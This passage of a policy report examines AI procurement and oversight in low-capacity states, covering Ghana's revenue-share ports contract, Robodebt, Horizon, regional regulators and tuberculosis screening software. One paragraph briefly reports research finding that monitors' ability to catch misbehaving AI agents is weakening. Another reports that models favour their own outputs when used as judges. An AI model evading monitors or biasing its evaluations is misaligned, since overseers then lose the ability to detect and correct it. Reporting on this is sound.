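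Cudjoe multiplies customs revenue of GH¢56 billion for 2025 by an assumed increase of 45 per cent, and then by a vendor's share of 13 per cent, to get GH¢3.28 billion. The 45 per cent seems to come from the pilot. News Ghana's *Government Defends Ports AI as Trade Groups Set Deadline* (2026) reports that Sarpong had said the system could raise revenue by 40 to 45 per cent. The finance ministry's later figure of 17.5 per cent would give about GH¢1.3 billion a year, which is well under half Cudjoe's estimate but still a large sum if the 13 per cent share is real.

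Cudjoe writes that the Traders Advocacy Group Ghana requested the contract under the Right to Information Act and went to court after a refusal. Akenteng (2026) also reports legal action over the GRA's refusal in *All you need to know about Ghana’s Publican AI System*. Both accounts date from 11 April 2026. No ruling seems to have been reported since, so the main terms remain secret nearly nine months after the system became compulsory.

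### Payment as a share of extra revenue

If Ghana does pay Truedare a share of extra revenue, the contract must define "extra", and the official figures already differ. The finance ministry's figure is $60 million a month and Sarpong's is $100 million. According to allAfrica, the GRA credited Publican with an extra GH¢1 billion (roughly $83 million) in April alone. At 13 per cent, the monthly fee could range from $7.8 million to $13 million.

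A contract that pays the vendor a share of increased revenue can also pay it for ordinary growth. Cudjoe projects that customs revenue would have risen from GH¢56 billion to about GH¢68 billion in 2026 without any AI. A contract that measured the increase from 2025 would pay the vendor GH¢1.56 billion for growth it had not caused. His projection may be too high, but a government that signs such a contract needs its own, and a ministry with few economists may accept the vendor's.

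A revenue share also changes what the vendor wants from the system. Suppose Publican flags a declaration and the importer faces a demand for extra duty. The vendor's expected fee is then:

expected fee = *s* × *D* × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *u*]

Here *s* is the vendor's share of the extra duty, *D* is the extra duty, *q* is the chance that the importer cheated, and *u* is the chance that an honest importer ends up paying anyway. The formula assumes that every importer who cheated pays. If *s* is 13 per cent, *D* is $1,000, *q* is 25 per cent and *u* is 50 per cent, the vendor can expect about $81, of which about $49 comes from honest importers. The treasury keeps the other 87 per cent of the duty, so it also gains when honest importers pay.

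A vendor paid a flat fee would earn nothing extra from a wrong assessment, but one paid a share earns more whenever appeals become slower or harder to win, because *u* rises. The treasury has some interest in high assessments whoever supplies the software. A share also gives that interest to the company that tunes the system, which could otherwise tell officials that the system was flagging too much.

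Kenya's fees could have a similar effect. The consortium earns 2.5 per cent of contributions, so it earns more when the premium formula overestimates a family's income. For the hypothetical farming family in Murang'a, the overcharge would raise the fee by about KSh 5 a month. The 5 per cent charge on claims may also weaken the consortium's motive to catch fraud. Kamau reports that SHA rejected about KSh 2.5 billion in fraudulent claims from Nairobi facilities. If the charge applies only to claims that SHA pays, those rejections cost the consortium about KSh 125 million in fees.

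There is no public evidence that either vendor has acted on these incentives, and SHA's rejections are evidence against it. Payment by results also has an advantage for a poor government, which pays little upfront and loses little if the system finds nothing. But the people harmed by the system's errors are not parties to the contract.

### When the lender chooses the supplier

A government that borrows to buy technology may have even less say over the vendor. China's Export-Import Bank normally requires projects under its concessional loans to use a Chinese contractor and make at least half their purchases from China. Export-credit agencies in other countries also favour their own firms. The choice of supplier can therefore be settled before a ministry has written its specification.

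Islamabad, Pakistan's capital, got its "safe city" network of police cameras through such a loan, worth about $125 million. The government gave the work to Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, without competitive bidding. In 2012 Pakistan's Supreme Court struck down the contract for breaking procurement rules. Huawei still built the network, which opened in 2016 with nearly 2,000 cameras. Two years later, after a senior police officer was abducted in the city, a minister told the Senate that the cameras could not identify faces or number plates. The court had enforced the bidding rules, but the police still did not get a system suited to the job.

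Loans like this usually pay for construction and leave the borrower to cover the running costs. Papua New Guinea borrowed about $53 million from the same bank for a government data centre, which Huawei built and which opened in 2018. A 2020 review for the country's National Cyber Security Centre found outdated encryption and firewalls that were already out of support when the centre opened. The building was also deteriorating because the government had not set aside enough for maintenance, but the government still had to repay the loan. Australia paid for the review and had already barred Huawei from its own 5G network, so it was hardly a neutral sponsor. Huawei said the centre met industry standards and the customer's requirements.

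### Could a thin state get a working system any other way?

Defenders of these deals can argue that a government with few engineers must buy from outside or go without. Kenya's Digital Health Agency supports this argument. The law makes it responsible for developing and maintaining the national health information system, but it had no employees of its own in the year to June 2025, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Digital Health Agency* (2026). With 17 staff on loan and KSh 100 million, half of which went on travel and allowances, it could not have built 43 systems itself. With outside help, the hospital software was at various stages of rollout in 24 of Kenya's 47 counties, and hospitals could submit claims online, although the auditors found gaps in coverage and problems in processing claims.

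Cudjoe argues that Ghana could have relied on local experts. He says they linked the country's mobile-money networks for about $4 million, avoiding a projected bill of $1.2 billion. The comparison comes from a politician praising his own party's record, and linking payment networks is a different task from estimating the world price of every import. Still, Kenya's case for outside supply does not automatically apply to a country with more local skill in the relevant field.

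Buying from a foreign company doesn't require every clause in the Kenyan contract. The company can build good software whether or not the contract says how many clinics will receive it. The limits on rival systems are easier to justify, because an investor who pays for data centres now and collects fees for ten years needs some assurance that the ministry won't move everyone to another system in year three. A government with cash could pay up front and ask for more control, while one without cash in effect gives up control in exchange for the investment, which limits it later when it wants to change something.

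Governments can have the same problem with free technology. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that British officials describe their partnerships with AI companies as collaborations rather than procurement. If an African health ministry took the same view of a donated model, it might skip the competition and contract review that a purchase would require, and end up with a memorandum that gives it no enforceable right to the model's logs.

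Better contract terms would help only if the buyer had staff who could use them. In the year to June 2025, the Digital Health Agency had no IT policy, disaster-recovery plan or data backup strategy, and had not carried out a risk assessment. Even if the contract had given it full access to the consortium's code, probably no one there would have had time to read it.

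## Would more trained staff solve the problem?

Kenya's Digital Health Agency would do its job better with more staff than the 17 it has borrowed. It is less clear that more staff would have changed how the government treated the premium formula. Researchers disagree about what causes weak oversight of AI, and so about how to fix it.

One view is that governments have too few people who understand these systems and should train more. Another is that skilled people would appear if someone paid for scrutiny, so funding has to come first. A third is that governments receive adequate warnings and ignore them, as Kenya's did before its insurance scheme opened, in which case more experts would mostly add to the warnings being ignored.

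### Is the shortage one of people or money?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the problem is funding, by which they mean that nobody has to pay for scrutiny. They cite a 2024 British government study that counted 524 firms selling AI assurance (testing, auditing and related services), with more than 12,500 employees. Only 84 of those firms specialised in it, but most poorer countries have nothing comparable. They also point to American securities law in the 1930s, which created the modern financial-audit industry almost from nothing. Their own audits and assessments in poorer countries needed only small teams and modest budgets, so they conclude that neither cost nor technical difficulty explains why audits are rare.

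Yet the same paper calls state capacity "the binding constraint". Its example is a landslide warning, which helps only if officials can get it to a village and then evacuate people. The two claims are compatible if they concern different abilities. With funding, a state could probably train people within a few years to measure the landslide model's errors. It would take much longer to build district services that act on the model's warnings, or a ministry that acts on the auditors' warnings. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are persuasive about the supply of auditors, but they go too far in saying that the gap is not at root a capacity problem.

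Even when a funder asks for an audit, as one did for the child-welfare model, the deployer may not act on the findings. New York City has plenty of money and auditors but has had a similar problem. Its law requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of hiring algorithms, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite research that found fewer than 5 per cent of covered employers had published one. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law applies to their software, so some of those that published no audit may have acted legally.

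### Robodebt had lawyers, analysts and a 400-person appeals branch

Two scandals in rich countries are a good test of whether a lack of trained staff is the problem. In both, a public body trusted a computer's figures over the people it accused, although neither case involved AI.

Robodebt was an Australian scheme, approved in 2015, for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave annual earnings. Unless the person supplied better records, the software divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights. This is accurate for someone with a steady wage but not for someone who was unemployed for half the year.

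Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly claims the full benefit. She then works for 13 fortnights at A$1,000 and claims nothing. Her average income is A$500 a fortnight, so the software calculates:

false debt = 13 × 0.5 × (A$500 − A$100) = A$2,600

She owes nothing. The amounts are invented, but the mistake is the one the scheme made.

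Officials knew of the problem before the scheme existed. In 2014, a lawyer in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. That year the Department of Human Services, which proposed the scheme, compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95 per cent differed. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officials then removed references to averaging from the minister's briefing. The proposal that reached a cabinet committee in March 2015 said the way the department assessed income would not change.

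Ignorance played some part. Two of the officials who developed the idea, neither of them a lawyer, misread a section of the welfare law as permitting it. But people in the other department had read the law correctly and told them it did not.

Later checks failed too. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled him, and the reply to his office left out the 2014 legal advice. The department also hired the consultancy PwC to help fix the scheme's clumsier parts, but never took delivery of its report, which was critical of the scheme.

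Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled against averaging in 2017. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averaging. The Canberra Times explains that an appeal would have made the cases public, so the department kept the problem from public view by accepting each defeat. The manager of its appeals branch later told the royal commission that she had not read a key ruling or the 2014 advice. The New Daily (2023) quotes her as saying that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, or about 33 per person. Staff had other work, but a much smaller team could have picked out the rulings that questioned the scheme's legality.

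Robodebt ended after Deanna Amato, represented by a state-funded legal aid service, took the government to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government agreed to orders declaring that averaged tax data could not establish her debt. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The royal commission linked the scheme to several suicides. The Federal Court approved a further settlement of A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. This brought repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion, according to the total given by Reuters (2025), more than three times what the government had wrongly collected.

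The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including better training for government lawyers and a possible staff college. Other recommendations would make warnings harder to hide by giving officials a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, having the tribunal publish important first-stage rulings, and giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people it investigated, but too little admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution.

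### Horizon's engineers knew about the bugs

Horizon is the accounting system that Britain's state-owned Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. The Japanese technology company Fujitsu supplied it. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions. In its first report, in July 2025, the public inquiry counted about 10,000 people eligible for compensation and said the scandal may have led at least 13 people to take their own lives.

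Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors. They could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office long denied. Sub-postmasters had complained from the start, and the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them in 2009. In 2012 the Post Office hired forensic accountants from Second Sight. In their interim report in 2013, the accountants described faults that had affected 76 branches but said they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. The Post Office emphasised the second finding. That July its own barrister, Simon Clarke, advised that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified as an expert had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but did not tell the people already convicted, and in 2015 it ended Second Sight's work.

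The law made matters worse. Until 2000, prosecutors in England had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. After Parliament repealed that requirement, courts presumed that computers were reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary. A sub-postmaster could hardly produce such evidence, because Fujitsu held the error log.

The Post Office's defence of Horizon failed only after 555 sub-postmasters sued. On 16 December 2019, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. The judge had heard computer experts for both sides and seen Fujitsu's internal records. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but most of that went on legal costs and repaying the company that had financed the case, leaving the claimants about £20,000 each on average. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in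 2024, months after a television drama made the story famous.

### What a low-capacity state would lack

Robodebt and Horizon show that skilled staff are not enough, but two notorious failures cannot show that skills are unimportant, because nobody counts the bad systems that competent officials quietly stop. Skilled people also helped to end both scandals, including legal aid lawyers, a law professor on a tribunal, forensic accountants and expert witnesses. Most of them worked outside the organisations responsible. A government that trains only ministry staff would miss the kinds of people who were most useful in Australia and Britain.

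Even with these people, Australia took about five years from the first legal advice to stop averaging incomes, and Britain took 20 years to establish in court that Horizon was unreliable. Many low-capacity states have few legal aid lawyers and no companies that finance lawsuits, and their newspapers depend on government advertising. An overcharged family there might have no realistic way to bring a case, and the government might not obey the ruling if it lost. Huawei built Islamabad's camera network even though Pakistan's Supreme Court had struck down the contract.

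Some low-capacity states have strong courts. In July 2024 Kenya's High Court declared the law behind the new health insurance scheme unconstitutional, mainly because the public had not been properly consulted. The judges did not need statistics to decide this. The Court of Appeal suspended the ruling in September, and the scheme opened in October. Neither court examined the premium formula, and IDinsight's report on the formula was not public.

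### How often does training change an agency?

*Using Training to Build Capacity for Development*, a 2008 report by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, assessed the training that the Bank financed, on which it was spending about $720 million a year. The report found that most participants learned something, but that the training improved their organisations' ability to do their work only about half the time. It usually failed because the course did not match the job, or because people returned to offices without the equipment, budget or managers' support to use what they had learned. The figure of half is rough because it is based on evaluators' judgments rather than controlled experiments.

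Later experiments are somewhat more encouraging. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen randomly assigned senior officials in Pakistan to a course on using statistics to identify causes. Months later, the trained officials were more willing to pay for evidence from trials and to fund a policy that such evidence supported. In Ghana's civil service, Azulai, Rasul and colleagues tested a course that encouraged officials to propose improvements at work. Training individuals improved their offices' culture and performance, but a version that added sessions for whole teams did less well. A short course can therefore change how officials treat evidence when nobody powerful objects to the results, but neither experiment tested whether trained officials would resist a minister who wanted quick savings.

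Trained people also have to stay. If an agency adds *h* trained people each year and a share *q* of them leaves each year, its trained staff will eventually level off at:

trained staff = *h* ÷ *q*

An agency that trains five people a year will eventually have 50 trained staff if 10 per cent of them leave each year, but only about 17 if 30 per cent do. At the higher rate, it would need to train 15 people a year to reach 50.

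Pay affects who applies as well as who leaves. When Mexico recruited community development workers in 2011, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi had some job advertisements offer a third more than others. The higher salary attracted applicants with better test scores and higher previous earnings, and they were no less committed to public service. But a data scientist can earn several times a civil servant's salary at a bank or abroad, so a raise of a third would not close the gap. Donors and vendors also recruit from the same small group of specialists, so a project meant to strengthen a ministry may hire away its best analyst.

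Emigration rates among educated people vary widely between countries. Docquier and Marfouk estimated that in 2000 more than 80 per cent of university-educated people born in Guyana, Jamaica and Haiti lived in richer OECD countries. For sub-Saharan Africa the share was about 13 per cent. The estimates are old, and they include people who left as children and studied abroad. Still, a small Caribbean state that trains five auditors should expect to lose some of them, while Kenya has a better chance of keeping or replacing its own. Governments sometimes require trainees to stay for a few years or repay the cost of their training, which delays departures but gives trainees no reason to stay afterwards.

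### Courses delivered and systems checked

Most international efforts on AI capacity measure how prepared a country is. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, offers a readiness assessment that more than 70 countries had begun or completed by 2025. It covers laws, infrastructure, education, research and public attitudes, and ends with recommendations to the government. A country can complete it without anyone testing an AI system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard suggest adding an audit of a working system to the follow-up, which would at least show the government where it lacks access to data or people.

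In a 2025 report under the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, the Secretary-General proposed a voluntary fund for AI capacity-building. Its initial target was $1 billion to $3 billion for computing power, data and skills. Even if fully financed, the fund could train thousands of officials without giving any of them the right to see a vendor's records. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* found that far more countries already had training courses than independent oversight bodies.

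Kenya takes part in more technical work through the international network of AI safety institutes, which tests advanced models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members, of which only Kenya and Singapore are from the Global South. They estimate that the institutes have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff. Kenya had no established institute when it joined in 2024. In 2025 members published joint tests of how well models' safeguards work in ten languages, including Kiswahili. A Kenyan clinic would benefit from knowing that a model's safeguards are weaker in Kiswahili than in English. But the network tests general models, and no member is responsible for checking the clinic's tool or the premium formula.

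According to Schwab and colleagues, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Across the sample, though, only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and four in five of the responsible bodies had been created for other purposes. Unless the new laws come with staff and money, they will add to the workload of already busy offices.

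A better measure of capacity-building would be how many working systems officials have examined, how many problems they found and how many the deployer fixed. Kenya's audit office already does something similar for performance auditing, reporting the audits it has published as well as the staff it has trained.

### Can AI stand in for missing auditors?

AI could reduce the number of specialists an audit needs. For the OECD study *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, Heyaca and Pallotta (2026) consulted 15 public audit institutions across 14 countries and the European Union about their own use of AI. The institutions were exploring AI to spot anomalies, process documents, organise knowledge and predict where risks lie. Use was still at an early stage, with a gap between pilots and routine operation. The obstacles included fragmented data and too few in-house technical experts,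 so AI may be hardest to use in the audit offices that most need help.

The study's consultations may already understate what is possible. In late 2026, the best models can complete many programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An auditor with modest statistical training could give a model a hospital's records and ask for missed cases and false alarms by age and sex, along with the code used to find them. A model could also compare a 200-page contract with a checklist, translate and sort complaints, or generate thousands of records with misspelled names to test a welfare-matching system. Current models could easily refit Kenya's premium formula from the household survey.

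They can't do the rest of an audit. Someone still has to obtain the records, interview nurses, visit families the system left out and persuade a minister to act. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *s*, the time an audit takes becomes:

new time ÷ old time = (1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*

If analysis and paperwork take 40 per cent of the time and AI makes them ten times faster, an audit takes 64 per cent as long as before. A team that completed four audits a year could complete about six. But where a vendor is withholding the data, the team would still have nothing to analyse.

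An AI system can also make mistakes that a small team fails to notice. The team can test the system by planting errors in the records. If the system finds all 30 planted errors of one type, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in ten errors like them. Auditors should also recalculate a sample of the results by hand.

Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. A ministry might use a vendor's model to judge whether the same vendor's clinic tool gives safe advice. The two may share gaps in their training, so the model could rate a wrong answer about a local disease as correct. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models tended to rate their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Using another company's model only partly helps. Kim, Garg and colleagues reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)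 that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

The risk is smaller when the model writes code to count deaths, because an auditor can check the code and the total. It is greatest when the model judges whether medical advice was safe, and in that case the team needs a local doctor to judge at least a sample of the advice. Using the vendor's service could also let the vendor see draft findings early, and could leave the auditors unable to work if the vendor withdrew the model. The audit office could avoid both problems by running a model itself, if it had someone to maintain it.

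Even well-resourced evaluators are finding the newest systems harder to oversee. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release, studies whether monitors can catch misbehaviour by AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on 2 December that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A trained statistician can check a regression like Kenya's completely, but a ministry that replaces its formula with an AI agent would need skills that the institute's own specialists are still developing.

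## Can regional and shared bodies supply the missing expertise?

A government that cannot keep five AI auditors on staff may be able to share them with its neighbours. Small states already share experts in medicines and aviation, where mistakes also kill people, and some of these arrangements have run for more than a decade. The shared experts have often done good work for little money, but governments have been slow to use it.

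### How medicines regulators rely on one another

Before a medicine goes on sale, a regulator should check the evidence that it works, the factory that makes it and how well it keeps in a hot climate. Many countries have too few pharmacists and scientists to do this for thousands of products. Under regulatory reliance, a regulator uses another regulator's assessment to reach its own decision and remains accountable for that decision. A few regulators go further and adopt another regulator's decisions outright. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* (Sithole, Ngum and colleagues, 2024) reports that Eswatini, Mauritius and Namibia accept South Africa's decisions, and Zanzibar accepts Tanzania's.

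The World Health Organization (WHO) has run the best-known shared assessment, called prequalification, since 2001. A manufacturer submits its data, WHO's reviewers assess them, and inspectors check the factory. If the product passes, WHO adds it to a public list that United Nations agencies and other large buyers use. With the manufacturer's consent, WHO also gives its reports to national regulators. The regulators confirm that the medicine on offer is the one WHO assessed, and can then register it within 90 days. Manufacturers accept the scrutiny because being listed gives them access to a large market.

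### Southern Africa's joint reviews

ZaZiBoNa is named after Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, whose medicines regulators founded it in 2013. They had long backlogs and high staff turnover, and struggled to assess complex medicines. All 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community now take part, nine of them as active reviewers.

*Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A company submits the same application to at least two active members. A coordinator asks one country to review it and another to check the review, and WHO checks the quality of both reports. Assessors from the active countries then discuss the product at a quarterly meeting and make a recommendation, but each government makes its own decision. Of the 203 applications completed by October 2019, 56 per cent received a positive recommendation and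 20 per cent a negative one, and companies withdrew the rest.

Zimbabwe's regulator lends the project its three coordinators, and the host country pays for each meeting. More money comes from inspection fees and from donors, including the Gates Foundation and the World Bank. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of only $2,768 for each joint recommendation.

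The target time for a recommendation is nine months, including the time companies take to answer questions. The median was five months in 2014, nine from 2015 to 2017, 18 in 2018 and nine again in 2019. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency* gives a median of 12 months for the 333 applications assessed by December 2021, which was still much faster than some members managed alone.

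A recommended medicine must still be registered before it can be sold. Niyibizi and colleagues found that 152 of 235 products (65 per cent) were registered after joint assessment, but that rate does not show how many countries registered each one. In Zimbabwe, ZaZiBoNa accounted for 11 per cent of all registrations in both 2017 and 2019 and 4 per cent in 2018, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*. Botswana, a founding member, put the first edition of its *Guideline on Submission of Applications for Registration* (2025) into effect in July 2025, nearly 12 years after the first joint meeting. The guideline lets a company choose a ZaZiBoNa route and submit the positive recommendation with its forms.

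East Africa has had a similar problem with delays in national registration. The median time for its joint reviews fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023, while the number of applications rose from 9 to 44. But countries then took a median of seven months to register a recommended product, against a target of three. None of the three African schemes that Sithole and colleagues compared had a binding legal framework, so nobody could force national regulators to act faster.

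### One full-time officer for 15 members

The Caribbean Regulatory System serves 15 members with a total of about 17 million people. From its start in 2016, it had one full-time technical officer and one or two part-timers, paid from a Gates Foundation grant. A team this small could not assess medicines from scratch, so the system accepts only products already approved by WHO or a designated regulator, such as that of the United States, Brazil or Cuba. The staff verify that the product is the same one that was approved, review the main documents and recommend it to members, who are expected to respond within 60 days.

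*An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines* (Liberti, Extavour and colleagues, 2020) found that the median approval time was 57.5 days for the ten products approved in 2017 and 148 days for the eleven approved in 2018. The system's full-time officer left in December 2017, and a part-timer did the work until a replacement arrived in March. The system had also begun receiving applications that needed more checking. A shared body with one main employee can therefore lose much of its capacity when that person resigns, just as a ministry can.

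Extavour worked for the system, which the paper calls effective and efficient despite having no data on whether members used its recommendations. *Pharmaceutical procurement among public sector procurers in CARICOM* later reported that the system had recommended more than 100 products since April 2017, but that few governments had bought them. The number of reviews is therefore a weak measure of the benefit to patients. The low uptake does not show that the reviews were poor, because governments may have had other suppliers or different needs.

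### The African Medicines Agency

The African Medicines Agency is a much larger attempt. The African Union adopted its treaty in February 2019, and the treaty came into force in November 2021, after 15 countries had ratified it. The agency did not begin operating, in Kigali, until October 2025. By late October 2026, 34 of the union's 55 members had ratified the treaty, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026). *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state* (Obinna, 2026) reports that the 34th was Nigeria, Africa's most populous country.

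In *The African Medicines Agency*, Ismail, Darko and colleagues (2026) describe the agency's plan to start with 43 core staff and add another 150 by 2030. The estimated staff budget for eight months of 2025 was $7.57 million. Members' contributions and donors are to fund the early years, with industry fees to follow. Delese Mimi Darko heads the agency, so the paper is an insider's account, though it discusses the difficulties openly.

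A pilot that began in 2023 tested the scientific work. Reviewers took on 21 medicines, gave 12 a positive opinion, rejected two and deferred seven. The 12 positive opinions took between 194 and 208 days, within the target of 210. National governments appointed the 78 assessors and 72 inspectors, so the pilot drew its staff from offices that were already short of them. *Veterinary medicinal product regulation in sub-Saharan Africa* reports that a parallel scheme for veterinary medicines in southern Africa stalled because the participating regulators could not spare assessors and had no money for meetings. The scheme has since resumed.

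The agency's opinions are not binding. Côte d'Ivoire reportedly approved a product within two working days of the pilot's advice, Tanzania within ten, Ghana within 21 and Zambia within 28. Many other regulators went back to full national reviews, often because their laws did not let them rely on the opinion. It is hard to tell how common this obstacle is, because Ismail and colleagues write both that 31 national regulators had provisions allowing such reliance by mid-2025 and that only some of the 31 ratifying countries did.

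The African Medicines Agency swore in seven expert committees on 26 October 2026, including one for medical devices and emerging diagnostic technologies, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). Many regulators treat software that diagnoses disease as a medical device, so this committee could plausibly review clinical AI. Its members would need statistical and software skills that a reviewer of generic pills may not have.

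### Aviation inspectors and crash investigators

Regional safety oversight organisations pool the inspectors who check airlines, pilots' licences and aircraft maintenance. Some only draft common rules and run courses. Others send inspectors to member states, and a few can issue certificates themselves.

The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority has unusually strong powers because six island states have written it into their own laws. It can license pilots and certify airlines in all six, which none of them could easily do alone. But the American regulator rates the states together, so when it found weaknesses in the shared authority in 2020, it downgraded all of them.

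The Pacific Aviation Safety Office, based in Vanuatu, supplies inspectors to about ten island states, whose officials make the final decisions. It had serious financial problems in its early years, and the World Bank financed a project to reform it. East Africa's aviation safety agency, based in Entebbe, has drafted common regulations and helps members share inspectors. It relies on contributions from its members' aviation authorities. Its parent organization, the East African Community, has repeatedly run short of money because some governments, notably South Sudan's, fell behind on their dues.

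Seven West African countries in the Banjul Accord Group (Cape Verde, Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone) created a joint agency in Abuja to investigate air accidents. A country that has one serious crash in a decade can't give a full-time team enough practice, so it may prefer to delegate an inquiry to a regional body, as the Annex 13 rules permit. The agency has trained investigators and promoted common procedures, but major inquiries completed under its own name are hard to find, and members' contributions have been unreliable.

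Nigeria has by far the largest aviation industry of the seven and its own investigation bureau, so it can offer the others expertise. But if a Nigerian airliner crashed in Gambia, the Gambian government might reasonably want some investigators who did not depend on Nigeria.

### Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, often in places with few radiologists. Software can score a digital chest X-ray for signs of the disease, commonly from 0 to 100. The health programme chooses a threshold, and anyone who scores above it gets a laboratory test, usually on sputum, for diagnosis.

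In March 2021, WHO conditionally recommended that programmes could use software instead of human readers to check chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over. It rated the evidence as low certainty. Its reviewers examined three products: CAD4TB from the Netherlands, Lunit INSIGHT CXR from South Korea and qXR from India. At thresholds that caught about 90 per cent of people with tuberculosis in screening, the software correctly cleared between about 23 and 66 per cent of people without the disease. The software could perform about as well as human readers, but a ministry could not use that range to predict its own results.

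Vendors' accuracy figures are hard to compare because each company may test on different patients. Independent researchers have avoided this problem by running several products on the same images and checking the scores against laboratory results. In *Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting* (2021), Qin, Ahmed and colleagues tested five products on images from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five did better than the radiologists, but when the threshold was set to catch 90 per cent of cases, only qXR and CAD4TB correctly ruled out tuberculosis in more than 70 per cent of people without it. In *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (2021), Codlin and colleagues used images from Vietnam and found that six of the 12 products matched an expert reader.

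In a 2024 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Qin and colleagues tested 12 products on people from a South African survey, 258 with tuberculosis and 516 without. The best had an AUC of about 0.9, and several fell below 0.8. AUC is the ranking score reported for the child-welfare model. The products generally did worst for older people, people with HIV and people who had previously had tuberculosis, whose scarred lungs can look like active disease. Two programmes using the same software can therefore get different results if their patients differ.

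In a randomised trial in Malawi, MacPherson and colleagues (2021) found that screening coughing adults for HIV, and using such software to screen them for tuberculosis, cut the median time to tuberculosis treatment from 11 days to one. Few patients in the trial had tuberculosis, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Setting the threshold, and resetting it after an update

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis, and is choosing between two thresholds. The accuracy figures here are invented.

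| Threshold | Cases caught | Healthy people cleared | Cases found | Laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 60% | 95 | 4,055 |
| Higher | 90% | 75% | 90 | 2,565 |

The lower threshold finds five more people and needs 1,490 more tests. At $8 a test, each extra case costs nearly $2,400 to find. A well-funded programme might pay that, but one with only 3,000 test cartridges would run out before it had tested everyone flagged at the lower threshold. An international laboratory can measure this trade-off, but it can't choose the threshold for a ministry.

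WHO and TDR, a research programme on tropical diseases that it hosts, published a toolkit in 2021 to help countries set thresholds. The work needs local patients with laboratory results. To estimate the share of cases caught, *s*, to within a margin *m* at 95 per cent confidence, a programme needs roughly:

confirmed cases needed = 3.84 × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *m*²

With *s* at 0.9 and *m* at 0.05, the programme needs 138 people with tuberculosis. If 1 per cent of the people screened have the disease, it would have to give about 13,800 people both an X-ray and a laboratory test to find that many. In clinics where 10 per cent of patients have the disease, testing about 1,400 would be enough, but the patients with tuberculosis there are probably sicker and easier to detect, so the result could overstate how well the software detects the disease.

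An update can undo this work. In the South African comparison, suitable thresholds differed between versions of the same product. For example, if the scores of people with tuberculosis follow a bell curve with an average of 75 and a standard deviation of 20, a threshold of 50 misses about 11 per cent of them. If a new version scores every patient ten points lower, the same threshold misses about 23 per cent. The vendor could still truthfully report that accuracy, as measured by AUC, had not changed, because the new version ranks patients in the same order.

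A programme can protect itself by saving its images and laboratory results, then running the new version on the old images and adjusting the threshold before the new version is used on patients. Collecting the 138 cases is expensive, but reusing them costs little. A regional laboratory could store such collections for several countries, provided it kept them from vendors, who might otherwise train their software on the test cases. Somebody would also have to know that an update was coming, which depends on the contract.

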